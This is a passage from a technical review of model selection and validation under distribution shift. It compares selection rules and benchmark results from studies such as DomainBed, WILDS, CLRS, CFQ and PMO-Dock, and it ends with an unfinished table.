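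The average gives eight categories of algorithm equal weight, and almost all of the gain came from string matching. Without that category, the averages are 77.7% and 77.8%. Jung and Ahn also took the original scores from an earlier paper instead of rerunning the model, so other differences in training may have contributed. The results support little beyond their conclusion that the benefit may depend on the task.

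Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, put some test-like examples directly into the validation set. The models answered questions about stories in which people move between rooms, and in one task the test stories had more sentences than the training stories. Half of the validation set came from the harder end of the training distribution and half from the more manageable part of the test distribution. If *a* and *b* are a model's accuracies on these two halves, its score is

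*a* × (1 − 2 max(0, *a* − *b*)).

The formula penalises models that do much worse on the test-like half, and the penalty can be too heavy. Accuracies of 90% and 80% give a score of 0.72, while 80% and 78% give 0.77, although the second model is worse on both halves. Duneau found that the models with the best such scores on the test data sometimes had lower test accuracy than others.

Duneau compared several validation schemes on five splits of the data, using models built from simulated quantum circuits. The validation scores were volatile, probably because the validation sets were small, and they led to good models in three of the five splits. Duneau still prefers these scores to in-distribution accuracy, which left too many candidates nearly tied, and suggests using a second validation set to choose among the finalists. Putting test-like examples in validation also weakens the protection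 that a harder test offers, because developers can tune on the easier part of the test range.

### Length rarely changes alone

SCAN's length split also keeps some combinations of commands out of training. For example, "walk around left" takes eight actions, so "walk around left thrice" takes 24 and cannot appear in training when the cutoff is 22. Newman and colleagues found this pattern, with "walk" or another verb and "left" or "right", in about 80% of the test examples at that cutoff. The relative models' scores rise steeply just where these commands begin to enter the training data.

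Newman and colleagues also measure whether a model produces the right content separately from whether it stops at the right point. They prevented their models from ending an output, then truncated it at the best place. At a cutoff of 26, accuracy was 0.00 by the usual measure and 0.76 by this one. Publishing both validation scores would let a developer see progress on content while the usual score is still zero.

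In CLRS, larger graphs also have more connections per node. The program that generates them usually connects each pair of nodes with a probability of 0.5, so the average node has 7.5 neighbours in a 16-node graph and 31.5 in a 64-node graph. Mahdavi, Swersky and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Better Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Tasks*, separated the two changes. They doubled the number of nodes from 16 to 32, the number of neighbours from four to eight, or both, and counted the percentage of graphs that a model got entirely right:

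| Algorithm | More nodes | More neighbours | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth-first search | 3.7 | 81.6 | 0.1 |
| Prim's algorithm | 53.2 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Breadth-first search | 97.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |

For Prim's algorithm, which connects all the nodes with the lowest total edge weight, a validation set with more nodes but the same number of neighbours per node would greatly overestimate performance on a test set where both change. For depth-first search, the number of nodes is the main difficulty. A designer who wants a harder test on the same axis therefore has to decide which features may change with size, and let the same features change in validation.

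### Methods that fit the axis

The harder-test design also needs shifts that can be ordered from small to large. Shifts between hospitals have no such order, but shifts to new combinations may. Keysers and colleagues built splits with compound divergence increasing in steps of 0.1, and found that accuracy fell as divergence rose (*R*² between 0.81 and 0.88). A designer might use a moderate divergence for validation and a high one for the test.

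Divergence is only a rough guide to difficulty. CFQ's three MCD splits have nearly the same compound divergence (0.69, 0.71 and 0.70), but the standard Transformer of Csordás and colleagues scored 40%, 10% and 11% on them. Each split also has its own training set, so a designer would need a new algorithm to place two evaluation sets at different distances from one training set.

Even when the shift follows a clear axis, a harder test can reveal only overfitting to the validation range, not a shortcut that works at every input size. One CLRS task is to find the bridges in a graph, the connections whose removal would split it into separate parts. Mahdavi and colleagues' model, trained on 16-node graphs, scored over 98% on the 64-node test. They then found that nearly all the bridges in the test graphs lay in chains of nodes hanging off the main body, so a model could find most bridges just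 by identifying those chains.

They then made 1,000 pairs of graphs with less obvious bridges. Each graph had two densely connected groups of nodes. In one graph of each pair, a single connection, the bridge, joined the groups. In the other, a second connection also joined them, so neither was a bridge. The model judged both graphs correctly in seven pairs (0.7%), while random guessing would get both right in 25% of pairs.

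A test with still larger graphs of the original kind would probably have missed this. *SALSA-CLRS* (Minder et al., 2023) has test graphs up to 100 times as large as the training graphs, compared with four times in CLRS, which leaves room for several levels of difficulty between training and test. But Minder et al. also criticise CLRS for generating its training and test graphs by the same mechanism, and the bridges show why that matters. A benchmark meant to show that a model has learned an algorithm should test it on graphs with a different structure as well as larger ones.

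## Which validation set picks the model that does best on the test shift?

A developer who has trained 20 models can submit only one. Every rule for choosing it depends on an assumption about how the test domains relate to the training domains.

### Four selection rules

Suppose a developer has labelled scans from hospitals A, B and C, and the benchmark will test the model on scans from hospital T. The developer wants to choose among 20 hyperparameter settings.

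In training-domain validation, the developer sets aside a fifth of the scans from each of A, B and C and pools them. They train one model per setting on the other scans and keep the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This assumes that training and test examples follow similar distributions. In support, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a theorem by Ben-David and colleagues that a model's error on the test domain is at most its error on the training domains plus a measure of how far apart the domains are. The theorem gives an upper limit on each model's error, but the model with the lower limit can still have the higher error. For example, if the limits for two models are 20% and 25%, their true errors could be 18% and 12%.

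In leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, the developer trains three models per setting, one on A and B, one on A and C, and one on B and C. They test each model on the hospital missing from its training data and average the results:

score(*h*) = (1/*k*) Σ<sub>j</sub> acc<sub>j</sub>(*f*<sub>h,−j</sub>).

Here *k* is the number of training domains, *f*<sub>h,−j</sub> is the model trained with setting *h* on every domain except *j*, and acc<sub>j</sub> is its accuracy on domain *j*. The developer then retrains the best setting on all three hospitals, for a total of 61 training runs instead of 20. This method assumes that A, B, C and T all come from one population of hospitals, and that the best setting for two training hospitals is also the best for three.

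With a separate OOD validation set, the developer trains 20 models on hospitals A and B and keeps the one that does best on hospital C. This takes little compute, and it scores the same model that the developer will submit, so it can also guide early stopping. But the model never learns from C, and the choice depends on the assumption that models that do well at C also do well at T.

Oracle selection uses labelled scans from T, so it needs no assumption about how T relates to the other hospitals. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz include it to estimate how much a better selection rule could improve results. They limit it to 20 queries per algorithm and don't allow early stopping, so it can still miss the best model.

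### The DomainBed comparison

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared three of these rules (all but the separate OOD validation set) in DomainBed, their software for testing domain generalisation methods. They trained 45,900 networks, covering nine algorithms and seven image datasets. They used each domain in turn as the test domain, and for each one they tried 20 random hyperparameter settings per algorithm. They repeated the whole study three times with new settings, starting weights and data splits, so that their error bars would include chance variation in the hyperparameter search.

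One of the nine algorithms was plain training, which simply minimises the average error over all the training examples. These are its average accuracies on the test domains, in per cent, from the July 2020 version of the paper:

| Dataset | Training-domain validation | Leave-one-domain-out | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 |
| Rotated MNIST | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 |
| VLCS (photos from four collections) | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 |
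| PACS (four styles of image) | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 |
| Office-Home (everyday objects in four styles) | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 |
| DomainNet (six styles of image) | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |

Models chosen by leave-one-domain-out validation scored 3.2 points lower on average than those chosen by training-domain validation, and the gap ranged from 2.1 to 5.2 points across the nine algorithms. With plain training, about four fifths of the gap comes from Colored MNIST. Without that dataset, plain training averages 69.5% with training-domain validation and 68.7% with leave-one-domain-out.

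The oracle's lead is just as uneven across datasets. Nearly all of it comes from Colored MNIST and Terra Incognita, and on Office-Home the oracle did slightly worse than training-domain validation. On most of these datasets, then, a perfect selection rule would have improved very little on training-domain validation.

The choice of selection rule also affects which algorithm looks best. CORAL, which makes the features of different domains statistically similar, had the highest average under training-domain validation. MMD, which does much the same with a different measure of similarity, came first under the other two rules. No algorithm beat plain training by more than a point under any single rule, but comparing results across rules can make the gap look larger. For example, invariant risk minimisation (IRM) averaged 69.2% with oracle selection, 2.2 points above plain training with training-domain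 validation. When both use the same rule, IRM is 0.3 points ahead of plain training under oracle selection and 1.0 behind under training-domain validation.

For this reason, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that anyone who proposes an algorithm also specify how to select its models, and label oracle results as such. With training-domain validation, no algorithm did significantly better than plain training, so they do not conclude that this is the right selection rule.

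### Why Colored MNIST defeats both rules

Colored MNIST has two classes and three domains. In the three domains, the colour of a digit disagrees with the label in 10%, 20% and 90% of cases. The labels contain deliberate noise, so a model that goes by the digit's shape can be right only about 75% of the time. The results for each test domain show where the rules fail:

| Colour disagrees with label in test domain | Plain, training-domain | Plain, leave-one-out | Plain, oracle | IRM, training-domain | IRM, oracle |
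|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 72.7 | 46.0 | 72.3 | 72.0 | 72.7 |
| 20% | 73.2 | 46.6 | 73.1 | 73.2 | 72.8 |
| 90% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 65.2 |

In the first row, the model trains on the 20% and 90% domains. Across the two combined, colour agrees with the label about 45% of the time, so it is nearly useless and the model has to learn shape. The model then gets 72.7% on the test domain, close to the maximum.

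Leave-one-domain-out trains on the 20% and 90% domains together only in the final step. A model trained only on the 20% domain learns to follow colour and is correct about 10% of the time on the 90% domain. A model trained only on the 90% domain learns the opposite colour rule and is correct about 20% of the time on the 20% domain. A setting that lets the model train well therefore averages about 15%, while one that makes training fail, so that the model only guesses, averages about 50%. The developer picks the setting that makes training fail and uses it to retrain on both domains. In the first row, five of the nine algorithms ended up between 49.3% and 50.5%, as this explanation predicts.

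In the last row, the model trains on the 10% and 20% domains, where colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time on average. Neither of the selection rules that work without test labels can reveal that colour will mislead the model in the 90% domain. Oracle selection raised IRM's average on the dataset from 51.8% to 70.2%, almost entirely by improving accuracy on that domain. IRM looks for features that support the same best classifier in every training domain. Colour does not quite qualify, because it is more reliable in one domain than in the other, so with suitable settings IRM can learn to rely mostly on shape. But a model that uses shape gets only about 75% on validation data from the training domains, ten points less than a model that uses colour, so a developer who selects by validation score discards it.

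The 20 candidates included the good IRM models, but the developer had no way to recognise them. A validation domain in which colour is uninformative would have provided one, as in the intensive-care experiment by Zhang and colleagues.

### Why WILDS points the other way

Koh and colleagues tuned plain training on six WILDS datasets in two ways, once with the ID validation set and once with the OOD validation set. They left out the datasets that had no separate ID validation set or whose validation data already came from the training distribution. Amazon and Py150, two datasets not described so far, test a model on product reviews by new users and on program code from new repositories. The scores below are for the shifted test sets, with standard deviations across repeated runs in brackets:

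| Dataset | Measure | Tuned on ID validation | Tuned on OOD validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Macro-F1 | 29.8 (0.6) | 31.0 (1.3) |
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | 65.8 (4.9) | 70.3 (6.4) |
| FMoW | Accuracy, worst region | 31.9 (0.8) | 32.8 (0.5) |
| PovertyMap | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | 0.46 (0.06) | 0.46 (0.07) |
| Amazon | Accuracy, user at 10th percentile | 53.8 (0.8) | 53.8 (0.8) |
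| Py150 | Accuracy on method and class names | 67.9 (0.1) | 67.9 (0.1) |

OOD validation was better on three datasets and made no difference on the other three. Koh and colleagues describe the result as similar or slightly better, which is as strong a claim as the data support. The largest gain, 4.5 points on Camelyon17, has a standard error of about 2.5 points over ten runs, and accuracy at the training hospitals fell from 98.7% to 93.2%.

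This seems to contradict DomainBed, where validation on unseen domains did worse. The results differ partly because the two studies tested different rules. With a fixed OOD validation set, developers score the model they will submit, while with leave-one-domain-out they score models trained on fewer domains. When there are only two training domains, as in Colored MNIST, each of those models is trained on a single domain and cannot learn which features stay predictive across several.

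The number of validation domains also matters. Suppose one setting is better than another by 2 points on average across hospitals, but the difference varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer measures accuracy precisely at each validation hospital, the chance of choosing the better setting is:

| Validation hospitals | Chance of choosing the better setting |
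|---|---|
| 1 | 66% |
| 3 | 76% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 32 | 99% |

The number of domains may explain the difference between DomainBed and WILDS. DomainBed's datasets have three to six domains each, while WILDS has 32 validation cameras in iWildCam alone, thousands of users in Amazon and thousands of repositories in Py150. Two wildlife photo datasets fit this explanation. With plain training, leave-one-domain-out lost a point on Terra Incognita, which has four camera locations, while OOD validation gained 1.2 points on iWildCam, though the two results use different measures. Camelyon17 doesn't fit, because it showed the largest gain with only one validation hospital.

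Another possibility is that the domains in WILDS are more alike. Koh and colleagues say that many datasets made by combining different sources have more drastic shifts than a model would encounter in practice. The model that does best on cartoons may not do best on sketches, whereas the task is much the same from one hospital to another. The 2.4-point loss on PACS supports this explanation, but Office-Home and DomainNet also combine very different styles of image, and the losses there were only 0.2 and 0.4 points.

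Differences in procedure may explain some of the rest. Koh and colleagues also used the OOD validation set to decide when to stop training. This could matter on Camelyon17, where Teney and colleagues found that longer training often lowers accuracy at an unseen hospital. Koh and colleagues reran the training but not the hyperparameter search, so their standard deviations leave out random variation in which hyperparameters were chosen. Their comparison covers only plain training. For the other algorithms they mostly reused the same settings, so the results do not show whether OOD validation would have found the good IRM models.

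None of these explanations covers every dataset, and no experiment has distinguished between them. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because on most of the natural datasets in both studies, the choice of validation data changed the test score by about a point or less. A fixed OOD validation set did no harm on any of the six WILDS datasets and may have helped on Camelyon17. Leave-one-domain-out validation with two or three training domains is much riskier.

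### When the validation ranking carries over

All of these results are for the single model that a rule selected. Nagarsekar and colleagues looked at the whole ranking of models, which held on the test data for their molecular tasks but not for their two protein tasks. They trained every network for the same 100 passes through the data, without early stopping.

One of their molecular tasks directly compares ID and OOD validation. The models predict lipophilicity, how readily a molecule dissolves in fats. The standard split groups molecules by scaffold, their core structure, so the validation and test molecules have cores that never occur in training. Nagarsekar and colleagues kept this test set but reshuffled the training and validation molecules together, which made the validation set in-distribution. They expected selection to fail, but the rank correlation was 0.72. The selected model's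 median error was 0.495, against 0.513 with the standard split. This small improvement means little because reshuffling also changed the training data, but shifted validation data clearly weren't necessary here.

The consequences of a low correlation show up when the validation choice is set beside a random one. These are median squared errors on the test data, with a different scale for each task:

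| Task | Rank correlation | Random choice | Chosen by validation | Best in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipophilicity, reshuffled | 0.72 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.477 |
| Drug response, new compounds | 0.19 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.667 |
| Amylase (an enzyme) | 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.58 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic Core (protein variants) | −0.10 | 23.05 | 22.92 | 20.58 |

On lipophilicity, selecting models by validation score gave more than two thirds of the possible improvement over a random choice. On the two protein tasks it gave almost none, although the pool contained much better models. Extending the search from 8 to 48 trials improved the selected model where validation rankings carried over to the test set, but not on Hydrophobic Core.

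Nagarsekar and colleagues also tried to make validation fail. Starting from the drug-response task, they moved the examples that were difficult for every model into the test set and the easier ones into validation. But the rank correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.83 in one run and 0.71 in another. Much the same examples were difficult for all the models, so the harder test set lowered every score by a similar amount. The construction is circular because it uses the models' test errors, but it does distinguish a harder test set from one that changes the models' ranking.

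### Six searches on medical images

Kutlusan and Li adapted a vision model to outline lesions in ultrasound images and ran similar experiments on colonoscopy and skin images. They chose every setting using ID validation data but also recorded scores on shifted test sets, so they could check their choices afterwards. In five of six searches, another setting did better than the chosen one on at least one shifted test set.

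That sounds worse than it is. This is their search for a learning rate on colonoscopy images, where the score is overlap with the correct outline of a polyp:

| Learning rate | ID validation | ColonDB | ETIS | CVC-T | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.651 | 0.856 | 0.744 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.569 | 0.827 | 0.709 |
| 0.001 | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.687 | 0.863 | 0.757 |
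| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.859 | 0.736 |

A rate of 0.001 scored best on the validation data but not on ColonDB, so this search counts among the five. But it fell short of the best rate on ColonDB by only 0.009, less than the 0.013 difference between two identical runs. Averaged over the three shifted sets, the four rates ranked in the same order as on the validation data, with 0.001 the best.

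Being best on every test set is a strict standard. If four settings were equally good and three test scores varied independently, the chosen setting would come first on all three only once in 64 searches. The searches show that one setting is seldom the best for every hospital, which would remain true with a shifted validation set. Kutlusan and Li caution that the searches do not show a measurable loss in performance from selecting on validation data.

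### Selecting by curvature instead

If validation data cannot rank the models, some property of the trained networks might. One popular candidate is the curvature of the loss around the final weights, usually measured by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Many researchers have linked better generalisation to flat regions, where small changes to the weights hardly affect the loss.

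Nagarsekar and colleagues tested this measure and a cheaper one of their own, which averages the squared activations of a network's hidden units:

*P* = max<sub>B</sub> (1/*L*) Σ<sub>ℓ</sub> ‖*A*<sub>ℓ,B</sub>‖² / (|*B*| *w*<sub>ℓ</sub>).

*L* is the number of hidden layers, *w*<sub>ℓ</sub> is the width of layer ℓ, and *A*<sub>ℓ,B</sub> contains the layer's activations on a batch *B* of training examples. The formula comes from a bound on the Hessian for the last layer. They expected both measures to become more useful as validation rankings became less reliable.

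On lipophilicity, choosing the model with the lowest eigenvalue gave an error of 0.521, against 0.495 for choosing by validation. On Hydrophobic Core, it gave an error of 25.33, worse than a random choice. Among networks with the same architecture on that task, those with higher curvature tended to have lower test error (ρ = −0.76).

On the molecular tasks, the activation measure correlated at 0.16 to 0.35 with the generalisation gap, the amount by which a model's test loss exceeds its training loss. But a model with a smaller gap can still have a higher test loss if its training loss is higher. For example, a model with a training loss of 0.40 and a gap of 0.10 has a test loss of 0.50, while one with a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30 has a test loss of 0.40. Adding the measure to the validation ranking helped slightly on lipophilicity but did significant harm on Hydrophobic Core,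 where a substitute for validation was most needed.

On Amylase, the activation measure beat validation in all 20 repetitions and cut the median error by 1.39. But in the typical network it selected, 99.8% of the hidden units were inactive on every training example checked. Such a network predicts the same value for every protein, which produces a low squared error on this task but is useless for finding good variants. After the researchers removed networks with mostly inactive units, the advantage shrank to 0.36 and was no longer statistically significant.

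Choosing the smallest network has no theory behind it, but it beat validation on Hydrophobic Core, with an error of 22.08 against 22.92. The best networks there were wide, but the smallest networks' other settings were effectively random and happened to be closer to the best values than the settings validation tended to select. Nagarsekar and colleagues therefore advise anyone proposing a new selection signal to compare it with validation and simple baselines, and to check the selected models for collapse. They tested only simple feed-forward networks, so the signals might work better for large pretrained models.

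### Making a shifted validation set from one domain

A developer with data from a single domain cannot hold out a domain for validation. Efthymiadis, Tolias and Chum (2024), in *Crafting Distribution Shifts for Validation and Training in Single Source Domain Generalization*, instead made an artificially shifted validation set. They took 76 image transformations from a standard software library and sorted them into ten groups by type. They then made ten new images from each ordinary validation image, using one random transformation from each group. The new images keep the original label because a person could still recognise the object.

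They compared this set with ordinary validation images as a way to choose among several published methods, plain training and their own method, which adds object outlines to the training data. On PACS, with photos as the only training domain, the method chosen on the transformed images was 22.2 points more accurate on the other styles than the one chosen on ordinary images. On Mini-DomainNet, a smaller version of DomainNet, the gain was 7.3 points. Accuracy on ordinary validation images had a weak negative correlation with test accuracy, so a developer relying on it would have rejected most of the methods that worked.

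These gains depend heavily on which methods were in the pool. On Mini-DomainNet, Efthymiadis and colleagues' own method scored 57.4%, while the others scored between 47.6% and 51.8%. A gain of 7.3 points is possible only if validating on the transformed images led to the choice of their method. That was the right choice, but a good selection rule looks more valuable when one method is clearly best than it would among closely matched methods.

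Tuning a single method brought much smaller gains. Using the transformed images to set the learning rate improved test accuracy by 1.0 point, and using them to set the weight on the outlines improved it by 2.3 points. Efthymiadis and colleagues suggest that a poor learning rate also lowers accuracy on ordinary images, so ordinary validation can detect it. The weight on the outlines mainly affects how well the model copes with new styles, which ordinary images do not test. Across seven combinations of dataset and network, selection on the transformed images reached more than 98% of the accuracy of oracle selection.

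Using the same transformations in training and validation leaks information. The validation images are no longer unfamiliar to the model, so their score overestimates accuracy on new domains. This happened with ACVC, a published method whose training included some of the same transformations. Efthymiadis and colleagues avoid the problem by dividing the ten groups of transformations in half. They train with one half and validate on the other, then swap the halves and average the two scores. After choosing the settings, they train the final model with all ten groups.

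The approach assumes that the real shift resembles some of the transformations. This is plausible for changes in colour, texture or sharpness, but filters cannot reproduce the differences between two hospitals' patients. A developer could also choose transformations to match a known test shift, which Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz prohibit for artificial datasets. Using every transformation in a general library, as Efthymiadis and colleagues did, makes this harder to do by accident.

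### Predicting accuracy from unlabelled test data

Sometimes a developer has inputs from the test domain but no labels. For example, a new hospital can supply scans long before anyone labels them. The simplest way to estimate a model's accuracy is to average its confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen answer. If the model is well calibrated, so that answers with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, this average equals its accuracy.

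Calibration often fails under a shift. For instance, Koh and colleagues cite evidence that confidence estimates drift over time. Choosing between models by their confidence would still work if every model were overconfident by the same amount, but there is no reason to expect that. If one model is 90% confident and 70% accurate, and another is 80% confident and 75% accurate, the developer will choose the first, which is less accurate.

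Another approach is to measure how far the test inputs are from the training inputs. Kutlusan and Li did this with maximum mean discrepancy, which measures the difference between two sets of image features. Among their shifted colonoscopy sets, CVC-T was the furthest from the training data, with a discrepancy of 0.200 compared with 0.113 for ColonDB. Yet CVC-T was also the easiest, with an overlap score of 0.867, about 12 points higher than on ColonDB. All 60 of its images also occur in ColonDB, so a subset of ColonDB was both further from the training data and easier than the whole set. Even an accurate distance would not help choose between models, because it gives each test set a single number that is the same for every model.

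No method can pick the best model under every shift without some labels from the test distribution. Suppose two hospitals have identical scans, but only one labels borderline lesions as tumours. Any estimate of a model's accuracy based on the scans alone will be the same for both hospitals, even though its actual accuracy differs. The more accurate of two models at one hospital may therefore be the less accurate at the other, and the scans alone can't show which to pick.

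## Can some datasets be kept for development and others for testing?

A harder test set is possible only when a shift can vary from mild to severe, as a shift in length can. For other shifts, Csordás and colleagues suggest gathering several datasets that share a generalisation problem, then developing on some and testing on the rest. They describe the idea in two sentences and did not try it.

A developer usually carries a method from one dataset to the next, because the trained model is of no use on the new dataset. A network trained on SCAN outputs sequences of actions and cannot produce COGS's logical formulas. The developer therefore uses the development datasets to choose an architecture and a training procedure, then trains a new model on the test dataset's own training data and scores it on the shifted test set.

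### SCAN and PCFG for development, COGS for the test

The experiments by Csordás and colleagues show how this might have gone. These are the accuracies of their four Transformer architectures under a shift:

| Architecture | SCAN, longer outputs | PCFG, new combinations | COGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.30 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Universal | 0.21 | 0.93 | 0.78 |
| Relative positions | 0.72 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
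| Both | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

A developer working on SCAN and PCFG would choose the last architecture, which is the best on both. It scores lowest on COGS, but only 4 points below the best. A developer working on COGS would choose relative positions, which is 7 points below the best on PCFG and 28 below on SCAN.

The choice of embedding scaling carries over better from PCFG to COGS. Shrinking the position vectors gave the highest accuracy on both. But a developer who had compared only the other two schemes on PCFG would have left both vectors unscaled, which is 16 points less accurate on COGS.

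Some settings, such as the number of training steps, have to change between datasets. Csordás and colleagues trained for 300,000 steps on PCFG's longer sequences and 50,000 on COGS. The benchmark's rules should therefore state which settings a developer may adjust for the test dataset, and which data they may use to do so. The test dataset's ordinary validation data are the obvious choice, but on COGS those scores are saturated.

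### Methods that worked on SCAN

SCAN inspired a series of specialised methods, some of which solved several of its splits. Furrer, van Zee and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Generalization in Semantic Parsing*, checked whether one of them, CGPS, also worked on CFQ. CGPS processes the words of a command separately from their arrangement, so that a new word can take the place of a familiar one. The researchers compared it with general-purpose networks, including a small version of the language model T5 with and without pretraining. The "jump" split tests commands that combine "jump" with other words, and the MCD splits are the ones with maximum compound divergence. Accuracies are in per cent:

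| Method | SCAN, "jump" | SCAN, length | SCAN, MCD | CFQ, MCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM with attention (an older type of network) | 0.0 | 14.1 | 6.1 | 14.9 |
| Transformer | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 17.8 |
| CGPS | 98.8 | 20.3 | 2.0 | 7.1 |
| T5-small, not pretrained | 1.4 | 19.4 | 0.9 | 21.4 |
| T5-small, pretrained | 84.1 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 28.0 |

CGPS would have looked like a breakthrough to anyone who developed on the "jump" split alone, but on CFQ it did worse than every general-purpose network in the table, even though Furrer and colleagues adapted its input format and searched for new hyperparameters. They had expected small gains, since replacing single words solves few CFQ questions, but this does not explain why CGPS did worse than the general-purpose networks.

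The result is a good argument for testing on a second dataset. It also shows that two datasets can both be described as testing new combinations and still favour different methods. The better method can differ even between SCAN's own splits. A standard Transformer scored 53.3% against an improved version's 30.2% on one split, but 3.0% against 11.6% on another, though scores varied widely between runs.

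Pretraining raised accuracy by 83 points on "jump" and 7 points on CFQ, but lowered it on SCAN's length split. A gain on a development dataset may therefore predict that a method will help elsewhere, but not by how much.

Furrer and colleagues also tried NSEN, a network designed for learning algorithms, which scored 2.8% on CFQ's MCD splits. It scored only 56.6% on a random split of CFQ, which means that much of its error was unrelated to the shift. Developers should report ID accuracy on each test dataset so that readers can identify such cases.

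### How to check that two datasets pose the same problem

"The same problem" could mean that the designers split both datasets the same way, or that the same methods succeed on both. The second meaning matters more for choosing a method, and a designer can measure it.

In *The Validity of Evaluation Results*, Sun, Williams and Hupkes (2023) ran six approaches on 18 splits of four datasets, SCAN, COGS, GeoQuery and Spider. In the last two, a model turns questions written by people into database queries. They compared the rankings of the approaches on different splits using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of approaches ranked in the same order on two splits minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

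The average τ between two splits was 0.22, so they put about 61% of pairs in the same order. Repeating the same split with new random seeds gave 0.76, or 88%, so noise explains only part of the disagreement. The average was 0.32 for the same kind of split on different datasets, slightly less than the 0.38 for different kinds of split on the same dataset. For length splits, τ was 0.01 between SCAN and COGS and 0.54 between COGS and GeoQuery.

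With only six approaches, a single τ is unreliable. If their rankings on two splits were independent, τ would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.35. The averages over many pairs are better evidence.

Only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits reached 0.7, the researchers' threshold for high agreement. One of the ten applied the same kind of shift to two different datasets, and five paired a shifted split with an ordinary random one. Strong agreement can therefore mean that some methods are better at everything. Before choosing which datasets to use for development and which for testing, a designer should run existing methods on all the candidates and check that the shifted sets agree with each other more closely than they do with ordinary test sets.

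Changing the vocabulary alone can alter how models rank. Sun and colleagues replaced words in some datasets with meaningless strings but kept the structure of the examples. The pretrained models lost much of their accuracy, while those trained from scratch did not. On one SCAN split, τ between the model rankings on the original and altered versions was below 0.3.

A designer should not choose datasets solely for how well they agree. Near-copies of one dataset would agree almost perfectly, but a method that exploited a quirk of the development copy would also do well on the test copy.

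Developers can tune on an external dataset if the benchmark doesn't provide one for development. Krueger and colleagues suggest choosing the hyperparameters that work best across all the domains of such a dataset. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who report this suggestion, caution that it is valid only if the datasets are sufficiently related.

### A benchmark built this way: PMO-Dock

*PMO-Dock* (Simonyan, Abrahamyan and colleagues, 2026), a drug design benchmark, reserves whole tasks for development. A method proposes molecules, and a program estimates how strongly each one binds to a protein. There are 11 validation tasks and 14 test tasks, in three categories. In hit generation, the method looks for molecules that bind well. In lead optimisation, it improves a given molecule while keeping the result similar to the original. In the specificity tasks, a molecule has to bind to one site more strongly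 than to a similar one.

Developers may tune as often as they like on the validation tasks, but on the test tasks a method may evaluate only 1,000 or 3,000 molecules per run. Developers may not assume anything about the proteins, starting molecules or binding sites in the test, but they can train on any data, as long as they did not use these details to choose it. Simonyan and colleagues selected hyperparameters separately for each category and fixed them before testing.

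They compared four methods, whose average scores were:

| Method | Hits, validation | Hits, test | Leads, validation | Leads, test | Specificity, validation | Specificity, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturn | 0.63 | 0.56 | 8.23 | 9.91 | 3.98 | 3.37 |
| ChemLlama | 0.41 | 0.40 | 8.99 | 9.90 | 4.09 | 4.41 |
| GenMol | 0.14 | 0.25 | 9.44 | 9.57 | 2.63 | 2.64 |
| Genetic-guided GFN | 0.17 | 0.01 | 8.44 | 9.01 | 2.05 | 2.05 |

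For hits and for specificity, the method that did best on the validation tasks also did best on the test tasks. For lead optimisation, the method that came last in validation came first in the test, but by a margin too small to be meaningful. Some of the validation tasks for lead optimisation barely distinguished the methods. On one, all four scored exactly 6.70, probably because none improved on the starting molecule, in which case the starting molecule's score is used.

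Hyperparameters often transferred poorly as well. ChemLlama averaged 4.09 in validation with settings chosen on the other specificity task, and 5.81 with the best settings for each task. Part of that gap is luck, because the higher average is based on the best of many noisy scores. Saturn's average on hit generation barely changed, at 0.63 with transferred settings and 0.65 with the best ones. Simonyan and colleagues conclude that where transfer is weak, a test task needs a validation task of the same category.

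Three of the nine lead-optimisation test tasks use a protein from the validation tasks with a different starting molecule, and every specificity task targets the same site. The benchmark therefore measures generalisation under a modest shift in those categories, which may be what a drug designer wants to know.

### Two validation films instead of one

*Predicting Brain Responses to Natural Movies with Multimodal LLMs* (Torrico Villanueva, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a second development dataset improved model selection for a team in the 2025 Algonauts competition. The task was to predict brain activity in four people as they watched films, and the organisers scored entries on six films unlike those in the training data. For each brain region of each person, the team averaged the predictions of the five models, out of 49, that did best in validation.

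The correlation between predicted and measured activity on the six test films was 0.2039 when the team validated on a nature documentary, *Life*, and 0.2085 when they averaged the validation scores on *Life* and a thriller, *The Bourne Supremacy*. The validation scores looked similar in both cases, so they could not be used to tell which choice was better. The gain from adding the second film was larger when the team averaged three models or used only one.

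An increase of 0.0046 is small, but a rise of about 0.003 would have moved the team from fourth place to second. This is one comparison on one set of test films. Because two films also provide more data than one, it does not show whether variety or quantity caused the increase.

### Why several test domains are harder to fit

Testing on more than one dataset also reduces how much a developer can gain by tuning on the test data. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured this with domains inside two image datasets. DomainNet has six styles of image, and NICO++ has photos from six kinds of setting, such as grass or water. In each dataset, they trained on three domains and tested on the other three.

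They then compared hyperparameters chosen on ordinary validation data with those from oracle selection. In one version, they made a separate choice for each test domain. In the others, a single choice had to serve two or three domains at once. The table gives the advantage of choosing on the test data, in percentage points:

| Test domains | One at a time | Two together | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|
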